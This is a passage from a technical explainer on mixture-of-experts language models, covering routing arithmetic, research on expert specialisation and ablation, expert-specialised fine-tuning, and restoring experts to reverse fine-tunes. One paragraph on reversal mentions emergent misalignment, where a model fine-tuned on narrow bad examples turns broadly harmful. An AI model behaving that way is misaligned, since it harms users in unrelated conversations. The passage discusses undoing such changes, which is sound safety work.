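# Fine-tuning, merging and restoring individual experts in mixture-of-experts language models

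## How mixture-of-experts models work and what it means to reverse a change

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model has layers that contain many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token (a word or a piece of a word). In each of these layers, a small learned function called the router scores the experts for each token and selects which ones run. The model can therefore have far more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, than it uses for any single token. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues described a gate that allocates inputs to local experts, though in that design all the experts usually ran on every input. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues made the selection sparse for very large networks. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the development from there to current models.

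Since each expert is its own block of weights, a developer can train some experts and leave the others unchanged, combine experts from different models, or restore the original experts later. How well this works, and how fully a developer can undo a change, depends on how the model's skills and behaviours are spread across its experts.

This matters in practice because the strongest models that anyone can download are MoE models. These are open-weight models, which Lambert (2026) defines in *Open Language Models* as models whose developers have released the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days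 behind. Both are MoE models. Brodsky reports in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* that Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines, is also an MoE model, with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Amazon's licence lets users fine-tune, modify and redistribute Ergo, according to Shivam (2026) in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Moonshot AI's licence allows the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with extra conditions for large businesses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore change the experts in these models or reverse such changes.

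### From a transformer layer to an MoE layer

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input through a residual connection, so the vector accumulates changes as it passes through the layers.

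The feed-forward networks hold most of a model's parameters. In PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, they hold 90 per cent, according to *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). A dense model, one without experts, uses all of these parameters for every token. An MoE model keeps the attention part but replaces the single feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts. For a token with vector x, the MoE layer does the following.

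1. The router holds one vector for each expert. It multiplies x with each of them (a dot product), which gives every expert i a score sᵢ.
2. The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores. The others do not run.
3. A formula converts the K scores into gate values gᵢ, the weights for the experts' outputs.
4. Each selected expert computes its output Eᵢ(x), and the layer adds these outputs together, each multiplied by its gate value.
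5. The layer adds x itself to the sum.

In one line, leaving out the rescaling of x that usually comes first:

y = x + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the K selected experts.

Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, computes its gate values by applying the softmax function to the scores of the K selected experts only: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over those K experts (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). The gate values are therefore positive and add up to one.

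Suppose a token has the vector x = (1, 2), and a layer has K = 2 and four experts whose router vectors are (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (−2, 1). The scores are 2, 1, −1 and 0, so experts 1 and 2 run, with gate values of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the weighted sum is (2.92, 0.54), and adding x gives (3.92, 2.54).

If further training changes expert 3, this layer's result for this token stays (3.92, 2.54), because expert 3 did not run. If training instead changes expert 1 so that it outputs (4, 1), the result becomes (3.92, 3.27), and the next layer receives this changed vector. That layer's router may then pick different experts, even though training did not change any router.

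Models differ in how they compute gate values. *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that applies the softmax to all the experts' scores and uses the top K values without rescaling them. In the toy case, this would give 0.64 and 0.24. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, passes each score through a sigmoid function and rescales the selected values to add up to one (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). This would give 0.55 and 0.45. When the softmax covers all the experts, a running expert's gate value depends partly on the scores of idle experts, so editing the router's vector for an idle expert still changes the output.

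Developers also have to stop the router from sending most tokens to a handful of experts. Cai and colleagues describe a common remedy, an extra training penalty that is smallest when all the experts receive equal shares of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a small bias for each expert, which is lowered during training when the expert receives too many tokens and raised when it receives too few. The bias affects which experts run but does not enter their gate values. Balanced use keeps the hardware busy, but as Li points out, it does not show that the experts hold distinct knowledge.

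### Shared experts and the size of experts

The experts in the toy case are routed experts: they process only the tokens that the router sends to them. Some models add shared experts, which process every token and need no score. Their outputs simply join the sum:

y = x + Σ Eⱼ(x) over the shared experts + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) over the selected routed experts.

A shared expert is meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. Some developers leave it out, as Alibaba did in Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts in each MoE layer and no shared one. Editing a shared expert affects every token, much as editing attention does. Shared experts therefore belong with the shared parameters, which every token uses: attention, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), normalisation, routers and shared experts.

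Designs also vary in how finely they divide the experts. Mixtral is coarse-grained. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts the size of an ordinary feed-forward network, two of which run. DeepSeek-V3 is fine-grained. Each MoE layer has 256 small routed experts, eight of which run, plus one shared expert. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines granularity as the width of an expert divided by the width of a dense feed-forward network. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists these widths as 2,048 and 18,432 for A.X K2, a Korean model with the same expert counts as DeepSeek-V3, which gives a granularity of one ninth. Smaller experts give the router far more combinations. Mixtral's router can choose 28 pairs in a layer, while choosing eight experts from 256 allows up to about 410 trillion sets.

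The table below compares these two models with five others. The three smallest are small enough for academic groups to experiment on, and their figures come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026). The figures for Ergo come from Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, and those for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

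| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per MoE layer | Routed experts that run | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 8 | 2 | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 |
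| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 |

Some authors count shared experts in the total, which is why Wang and colleagues give DeepSeek-V2-Lite 66 experts with eight active.

Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than the 56 billion parameters its name suggests, because its experts are only feed-forward networks and share one set of attention weights. Each expert belongs to a single layer, so expert 5 in layer 10 is unrelated to expert 5 in layer 11, and each layer's router makes its own selection. In DeepSeek-V3, the first three of the 61 layers are dense, and a token passes through eight routed experts in each of the other 58, or 464 in total. The model processes a line of Python using experts spread across these layers, together with the shared parameters, so nobody can extract a single "Python expert", even if some experts turn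 out to run mostly on code.

The published dimensions of DeepSeek-V3 allow a rough estimate of how much of the model lies in its routed experts. Each expert has three weight matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. The 14,848 routed experts together hold about 654 billion parameters, 97 per cent of the model. Only 464 of them run for a given token, and they account for about 20 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. Replacing every routed expert would therefore change nearly all of the model's parameters but leave close to half of those used for each token unchanged.

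### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the expert delta

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples than the original training used. The base model is the model as it was before the change. If W is one of its weight matrices, fine-tuning produces

W′ = W + ΔW,

where ΔW is everything that the training added. For an expert, these differences taken over all its matrices make up the expert delta: its weights after training minus its weights in the base model. An expert that stayed frozen during training has a delta of zero. In full fine-tuning every parameter is free to move, but a token gives no direct training signal to experts that did not process it, so the deltas can differ greatly in size from one expert to the next. A developer can also freeze everything except a chosen set of experts.

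Training all the entries of ΔW takes a great deal of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains two thin matrices instead and multiplies them:

ΔW = (α/r) B A.

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often between 1 and a few hundred, and α sets the strength of the update. One expert matrix in DeepSeek-V3 has about 14.7 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA update for that matrix has 8 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 73,728 trainable numbers, about 0.5% as many, but an update of rank r can change the matrix's output in only r independent directions.

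An MoE layer offers several places to attach such an update. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared them in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, using three MoE models and two tasks, mathematics and the classification of users' intentions. Rank-1 updates to the experts' own weights averaged 68.5 per cent. A bypass, which is a small trainable network running alongside the whole MoE layer, averaged 68.4, and separate bypasses around the individual experts averaged 64.7. The bypasses lowered the models' scores on two general tests, whereas the rank-1 updates raised one score slightly and lowered the other by 1.4 points. For reversal, the form of the update matters as much as these scores, because a bypass changes the layer's output while leaving every expert delta at zero. Comparing the experts' weights with those of the base model would therefore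 show no change.

Developers can keep a LoRA update in a separate file and remove it to recover the base model, but they often add the update to the stored weights instead. Subtracting it later may leave rounding errors, especially in a low-precision format such as the 4-bit weights in which Moonshot AI distributes Kimi K3. A safer method is expert restoration, which replaces a changed expert with the same expert from a saved copy of the base model.

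### What counts as reversing a change

People who speak of undoing a fine-tune may have quite different results in mind.

Exact reversal means that every weight again equals its value in the base model, which anyone with both sets of weights can check by comparing the files. If a developer trained only routed experts, restoring all the changed ones reverses the change exactly. If the training also changed attention or a router, restoring the experts is not enough, because the rest of the model still feeds them different vectors or gives them different gate values. For example, Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and replacing some of the attention layers, as reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Putting the K3 experts into K3.1 Pro would not bring back K3, even if they fit. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone who wants K3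 can download it instead.

Behavioural reversal means that the model acts as the base model did, even if its weights differ. Exact reversal guarantees this if the software and settings are the same, but matching behaviour does not show that the original weights were restored. Evidence for behavioural reversal always comes from a set of test prompts, which can miss a remaining change. In the toy layer, for example, a change to expert 3 does not affect the output as long as the test tokens go to experts 1 and 2, but it may do so once the router sends a token to expert 3.

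Selective reversal removes one behaviour and keeps the other things the model learned. A developer would want this after fine-tuning a model to write code and finding that it had also become harmful in unrelated conversations. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Exact reversal would remove the coding skill along with the harmful behaviour. Restoring individual experts can separate the two only to the extent that they depend on different expert deltas. If they depend on the same deltas, restoration removes the skill too, and if the harmful behaviour comes from changes to attention, restoring experts may not remove it.

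## What individual experts specialise in

Researchers test whether experts divide a model's skills between them by recording which experts the router selects for different kinds of text, and by switching experts off to see what the model loses. Routing records alone have led researchers to opposite conclusions, even about the same model.

### Routing measurements that disagree

In 2024, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek recorded the routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on six tasks: maths, code, recognising users' intentions, summarising customer service calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee. Within each task, a few experts received most of the total gate value. They then drew two independent samples from each task, listed the six most used experts in every layer for each sample, and counted how many experts each pair of samples shared per layer. Samples from the same task shared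 nearly all six, while samples from different tasks shared almost none. Two random lists of six from a layer's 64 routed experts would share 0.56 experts on average (6 × 6/64), so the overlap between different tasks was close to chance. Methods for choosing which experts to fine-tune build on these measurements.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined the same model and found almost the reverse. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains, such as mathematics, physics and the humanities. For each pair of domains, they compared the two sets of top six experts, dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.867, or roughly 5.6 shared experts out of six. They call this stable group a "standing committee" and also found one in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

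The choice of text probably explains much of the conflict. MMLU questions all have the same format, and Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. The DeepSeek team averaged over whole texts that looked very different from each other. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that format itself affects which neurons, the individual units inside an expert, contribute most to the layer's output. Across six models, the top neurons for multiple-choice and free-form text on the same subject overlapped by 35 per cent on average. Two samples that matched in both subject and format overlapped by 61 to 67 per cent.

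### Words or topics

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a long-running dispute about what experts respond to. Some researchers hold that experts cover broad domains such as biology or code. Others, including the developers of Mixtral and the earlier open model OpenMoE, found that experts respond mainly to individual tokens and syntax. If so, an expert might process punctuation marks or articles ("a", "the") whatever the text is about, and editing it would affect nearly all English text rather than one skill.

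The router's arithmetic explains why both patterns appear. If P is the matrix of router vectors, two tokens with vectors x and x′ receive scores Px and Px′, and

‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖x − x′‖.

Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. A token's vector depends mostly on the token itself in early layers and more on the context in later layers. When they put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a coding context, GPT-OSS-20B used largely the same experts for both in its first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers.

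The bound does not prevent tokens with very different vectors from going to the same expert, so the texts an expert processes need not form a category that a person would recognise.

### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than domain specialists or token processors. They first trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and loops in code, from between one and 64 neurons. A single neuron was often enough in MoE models, while dense models usually needed more. The comparison somewhat favours MoE models, because their classifiers could use the best of many experts and saw only tokens that the router had already sent to that expert.

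They then labelled whole experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They ran two million tokens of varied text through each model. For each expert, they ranked 32-token snippets by the highest value of gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the length of the vector that the expert adds to the layer's output. A language model read 20 of the top 40 snippets, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely to come next, and wrote a one-sentence label. A separate language model received only the label and 20 other snippets, half of them from different experts, and picked the ones that fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of selected snippets that were correct with the share of correct snippets that were selected.

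The labels fell into four main roles:

| Role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological word parts, such as "-amine" |
| Syntactic | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Promotes likely continuations after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Semantic | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes the vocabulary of patents and legal documents |
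| Operational | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes brackets in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas |

Some experts were far narrower. One in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

To check the labels without a language model's judgement, Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and scored how far each expert departed from its layer's average, from 0 (identical to the average) to 1 (no overlap with it). They scored both the tokens that each expert received and the tokens that it promoted. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 narrow clusters than with ten broad ones. Finer clusters tend to raise the score for any expert, so the low scores on broad clusters are better evidence against domain specialists than the difference between the broad and narrow scores.

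Case studies from OLMoE show that an expert's input can be a misleading guide to what it specialises in. The LaTeX expert in the table, which has an F1 score of 1.0, receives tokens of every kind (0.07 with 5,000 clusters) but promotes a narrow set of closing brackets (0.35). Expert 59 in layer 14 handles the rules of role-playing games, with an F1 score of 0.82. The router sends it mostly connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", so its input alone would suggest that it specialises in function words, but it promotes terms such as "raid" and "spell".

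The third case, expert 60 in layer 9, shows the opposite problem. Its label was "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", and it scored 0.88. On closer reading, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects letter sequences such as "iy" and "az", which are common in such names. A developer who relied on the label would expect an edit to affect knowledge about Asia and Africa, but the edit might mainly affect spelling.

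Other labels failed outright. One Qwen3 expert was labelled as responding only to philosophical, legal or logical propositions, but it responds to explanations on any subject, so the label scored 0.30.

Herbst and colleagues also wrote 20 new sentences to fit the label of each of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word, and often it was first. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time. This confirms that the labels predict routing. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the expert ran. The test also measured contributions without removing any experts.

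In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) dispute that an expert has a single role. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a token's vector down into a few recognisable features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They then grouped the features of all the experts into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its 20 features would fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B.

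These results are compatible with those of Herbst and colleagues, who built and tested their labels on the snippets where each expert contributed most. An expert may have one strong role and several weaker, unrelated ones that such a label would leave out.

Zhou and colleagues' neuron-level results support this picture. They selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each domain. The neurons selected from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for samples from different domains. For a given domain, 13 to 23 per cent of experts contained 66 to 83 per cent of the domain-specific neurons. Skills therefore cluster in certain experts, but those experts also hold neurons for other domains, so replacing a whole expert replaces parts of several skills.

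### Why frequent use does not show necessity

An expert can run on most of a task's tokens without the task depending on it. Its output may be close to zero, or the other selected experts may supply much the same information. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that load balancing can also keep the router from selecting the most useful experts.

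Ablation directly tests whether an expert is necessary. The researcher sets the expert's output to zero, which removes the term gᵢEᵢ(x) from the layer's sum, and measures how much the loss rises. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used ablation to test whether routing statistics identify the experts that matter in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They tested four measures, including how often the router selects an expert and the expert's average gate value when selected. At 200 token positions per layer, they switched off the active expert that ranked highest on a measure and, separately, the one that ranked lowest. Removing the highest-ranked expert should do more damage if the measure is a good guide, but it did not reliably do so in any of 60 combinations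 of model, layer and measure. An expert's gate value for the particular token weakly predicted the damage in OLMoE's last layer.

A second experiment by Engmann and colleagues suggests why. They removed up to seven of the eight running experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time. Removing seven raised the average loss by 0.02 to 0.08 in the five early and middle layers tested, equivalent to making the correct token 2 to 8 per cent less likely. In the last layer the loss rose by 0.43, equivalent to 35 per cent less likely. The median token hardly changed in that layer, but at the worst-hit 5 per cent of positions the correct token became at least about 14 times less likely. These figures come from removing experts at single tokens in Wikipedia text, so they are weak evidence about rare skills or about removing an expert everywhere.

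Other ablations have found experts that a task does need. Bai and colleagues trained only the routers on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts well-known facts, this raised OLMoE's share of exactly correct answers from 28 to 76 per cent. Switching off the experts that the new routers used most then cut the score by 73.2 per cent in OLMoE and 44.2 per cent in another model, MiniCPM-MoE. Switching off the same number of experts that the original routers had favoured did less harm. Because the training did not change the experts, the useful ones were already in the original models, but counting the original routers' selections would have missed many of them. The ablation was done on the retrained models, so it does not show which experts the original models needed.

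Single facts are harder to trace to particular experts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes a way to look for these experts using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. When the researchers switched off the experts they had found for each question, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of 381 questions (18 per cent) correctly in any language. Switching off experts found for a different question caused only slightly more failures than switching off random ones, so general damage to the model alone does not explain the 69 failures.

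Ablation results also depend on the test text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of GPT-OSS-20B, choosing them by their use on one handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts but substantially on the model's answers, so experts that seemed dispensable for processing prompts were needed for generating answers.

Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons in the routed experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model scored 0.6 per cent on HumanEval, a programming test, when they used texts from eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, and 63.4 per cent when they used only five domains of free-form text. Its programming ability therefore depended heavily on which neurons remained, and the selection did not follow the boundaries between experts.

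### Predicting the effect of editing one expert

A developer can predict fairly well which tokens an edit to an expert will directly affect by running the unedited model on suitable text and recording when the router selects that expert. The text must include both prompts and the model's own answers. The record may become outdated after training. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on a mixture of Hebrew and English moved Hebrew tokens away from a narrow group of experts and towards experts that both languages used.

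The edit's effect on a named skill is much less predictable. Neither a high selection rate nor a convincing label shows that the skill depends on the expert. To find out, the developer has to ablate the expert and test the skill, along with unrelated skills that may rely on the same expert. In a model with many small experts, removing one from an early or middle layer will probably have a small average effect, but removing one from the last layer may have a large effect on a few tokens.

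Ablation is also a limited guide to editing, because it removes what an expert contributes, whereas training can make the expert contribute something new. In the toy layer from the previous section, removing expert 2 lowers the second number of the result by 0.54. If training made that expert output (0, 20) instead of (0, 2), the same number would rise by almost 5. So an expert that is safe to remove is not necessarily safe to retrain. A skill may also need an expert but not the changes that fine-tuning made to it. Restoring the base version of that expert would then leave the skill intact, even though ablation would destroy it.

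*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in experiments on very small experts, the combined effect of two experts in different layers was close to the sum of their separate effects, while two experts in the same layer interfered with each other. A developer who plans to change several experts in one layer therefore needs to test them together, because tests on single experts may not predict the combined effect.

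## Fine-tuning only the experts a task uses

Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning (ESFT) trains the experts that the router selects most often for a task and freezes the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, after finding that each of their six tasks used its own small group of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They expected it to provide most of the benefit of full fine-tuning with fewer resources and less damage to the model's other skills.

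Engmann and colleagues' ablations showed that frequent selection is a poor sign that a task depends on an expert. Selection rates may still help a developer decide which experts to train, because an expert that the router rarely selects for a task learns little from that task's data.

### How ESFT chooses experts

The method has four steps.

1. Draw 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens at random from the task's training data, which gives 131,072 tokens.
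2. Run the base model on them and score every routed expert in every layer.
3. In each layer, take the highest-scoring experts in order until their scores add up to at least a threshold p.
4. Train those experts on the task and freeze everything else, including the routers, attention and shared experts.

Wang and colleagues chose this sample size because two separate samples of it gave largely the same top experts for every task.

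They offer two ways to score an expert. ESFT-Gate uses its average gate value:

Gᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) Σₜ gᵢ(j, t).

Here N is the number of sequences, Lⱼ is the length of sequence j, and gᵢ(j, t) is the gate value of expert i for token t of that sequence. It is zero whenever the router does not select the expert. ESFT-Token ignores the size of the gate value and counts selections:

Rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) Σₜ 1[gᵢ(j, t) > 0] / K.

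The term 1[…] equals 1 if the router selected the expert and 0 if it did not. Dividing by K, the number of routed experts that run for each token, makes the scores in a layer add up to one. Wang and colleagues set p to 0.1 for ESFT-Gate and 0.2 for ESFT-Token.

Suppose a layer has 16 routed experts and K = 2, and a sample of 1,000 tokens produces these invented figures:

| Expert | Tokens that selected it | Average gate value when selected | Token score Rᵢ | Gate score Gᵢ |
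|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 220 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Other 12 together | 1,160 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.174 |

Expert 1's token score is 240/(1,000 × 2) = 0.12, and its gate score is 240 × 0.10/1,000 = 0.024. ESFT-Token starts with expert 1, whose score is below the threshold of 0.2, and adds expert 2, which brings the sum to 0.23, so it trains experts 1 and 2. ESFT-Gate starts with expert 3 and adds expert 2, which brings the sum to 0.115, above its threshold of 0.1, so it trains experts 2 and 3. It leaves out expert 1, the busiest expert in the layer, because the router gives it little weight.

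The gate scores in this layer add up to 0.331, so a threshold of 0.1 is almost a third of their total. The same happens in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which does not rescale its gate values. In a model that does rescale them, such as Mixtral, a threshold of 0.1 would usually select fewer experts. A developer who moves ESFT-Gate to another model therefore has to set the threshold again.

The router can still send any token to any expert during and after training. With p = 0.2, the trained experts account for only about a fifth of all selections, but Wang and colleagues found that they process many of a task's important tokens. In maths, the tokens sent to the largest number of trained experts were mainly numerals. In legal cases, they included the Chinese words for "plaintiff" and "defendant".

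### Results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Wang and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite on general instructions that contained no maths or code, so that the model had room to improve in both. They then fine-tuned the resulting model separately on each of the six tasks, for up to 500 steps. For comparison, they used full fine-tuning and a rank-8 LoRA update on nearly all the weight matrices. Maths and code had two tests each, and the other four tasks had one each. GPT-4 marked the summaries, legal predictions and translations against reference answers. To measure general ability, they used seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

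| Method | Task average | General average | Storage for the trained weights | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6 | 62.4 | none | none |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 | 28.6 GB | 28.5 minutes |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 | less than ESFT | 16.5 minutes |
| ESFT-Gate | 50.2 | 60.6 | 3.20 GB | 20.9 minutes |
| ESFT-Token | 49.4 | 61.5 | 2.57 GB | 19.8 minutes |

Both versions of ESFT performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks and lost less general ability. They trained an average of 2 to 15 of the 66 experts in each layer, depending on the task. ESFT reduces training time much less than it reduces storage because the whole model still has to process every training sequence.

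Most of the improvement came from tasks that the starting model could barely do. ESFT-Gate raised the score from 16.8 to 78.6 for recognising users' intentions and from 17.1 to 49.1 for legal prediction. On the two code tests, none of the methods gained more than 1.2 points. LoRA's low average partly reflects its small rank, but when Wang and colleagues tried ranks up to 512 on the maths task, ESFT still scored higher.

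The general averages in the table understate how well ESFT protects other skills, because every method there used an equal mix of task data and general instructions, which was intended to limit forgetting. When Wang and colleagues used the task data alone, general ability was 62.3 for ESFT-Token and 62.2 for ESFT-Gate, almost the same as in the starting model. It was 58.5 for full fine-tuning and 55.0 for LoRA. They also gave maths and code tests to the models trained on the other four tasks. The starting model averaged 40.5, the ESFT models 39.7 and 39.8, the fully fine-tuned models 31.5, and the LoRA models 28.1.

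### Where a skill can be learned

To test whether the choice of experts matters, Wang and colleagues trained the same number of experts in each layer but chose them at random. This lowered the task average by 2.8 points for ESFT-Token and 4.4 for ESFT-Gate. More than half of the loss came from Cherokee translation, where scores fell by 13.5 and 20.4 points. Across the other seven tests, the average losses were about 1.4 and 2.2 points. The models trained with random experts still averaged 46.6 and 45.8, higher than with LoRA.

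The selection scores therefore explain only part of ESFT's success, since training a limited set of experts works fairly well even when the set is arbitrary. Cherokee may be an exception because it has its own script. If the router sends its unusual tokens to a narrow group of experts, randomly chosen experts would receive few of them.

A second ablation varied which parts of the model were free to change:

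| Parts trained | Trainable parameters | Task average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| Selected routed experts and all shared parameters | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Selected routed experts and shared experts | 1.85 billion | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Selected routed experts only (ESFT-Token) | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| All shared parameters, no routed experts | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
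| Shared experts only | 450 million | 47.4 | 61.2 |

Training only the shared experts raised the task average from 33.6 to 47.4, which is 79 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. So the model can also learn a task outside the routed experts that the task uses most. This is unsurprising because the layer adds the outputs of both kinds of expert, and training can often produce the same change in the sum through either kind.

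Where a fine-tune puts a new skill therefore depends heavily on which weights the developer trains, so it is weak evidence of where the base model kept related skills. If a developer trains shared and routed experts together, restoring only the routed experts may leave much of the new skill in place.

Training only the shared experts scored 26.0 on Cherokee translation, compared with 36.2 for ESFT-Token. With nearly the same number of trainable parameters, training the selected routed experts scored 0.4 points higher on the tasks than training all the shared parameters, and 1.5 points higher on general ability. In this experiment, the main advantage of training the routed experts was that it disturbed other skills less.

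Training attention seems to be a worse way to add a new skill than training experts. Li, Ye and colleagues also compared the two, using similar numbers of trainable parameters. Updating only the expert part of each layer averaged 68.6 per cent, and updating only attention averaged 61.7. The attention updates lowered scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following by 10.4 and 7.9 points, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for the expert updates. The comparison supports training the expert part of the model, but it doesn't show which experts to select, because a single low-rank branch served all the experts in a layer.

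Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested ESFT only on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because no other suitable fine-grained model was available. They also had to simulate large experts to find out whether ESFT needs small ones, which they did by tying together groups of two or four experts that often ran on the same tokens. On maths, ESFT's scores fell more steeply than those of full fine-tuning when experts were grouped, and ESFT had to train more experts. This is only indirect evidence about models such as Mixtral, because a tied group of small experts may behave differently from one large expert trained as a unit.

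### Storing a fine-tune as a set of experts

ESFT changes only the experts it trains, so a developer who already has the base model needs to store only those experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they took up 9 to 11 per cent of the space of a fully fine-tuned model. Storing one base model and ten sets of trained experts would take between 54 and 61 GB, compared with 286 GB for ten fully fine-tuned models.

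The developer can save either the trained weights or the expert deltas. Both take the same space at the same precision, because each holds one number per weight. Trained weights are safer because loading them causes no rounding errors. The developer can also use the list of trained experts to see which base experts to restore to reverse the fine-tuning exactly.

The files would still be large for the biggest models. If a developer trained 20 of the 256 routed experts in each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers, the trained experts would contain about 51 billion parameters, or roughly 100 GB at two bytes each. Rank-8 LoRA updates for the same experts would contain about 257 million parameters, or about 0.5 GB.

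Li, Ye and colleagues explain why such small updates can have a broad effect. In the models they analysed, an expert computes

E(x) = D[σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux],

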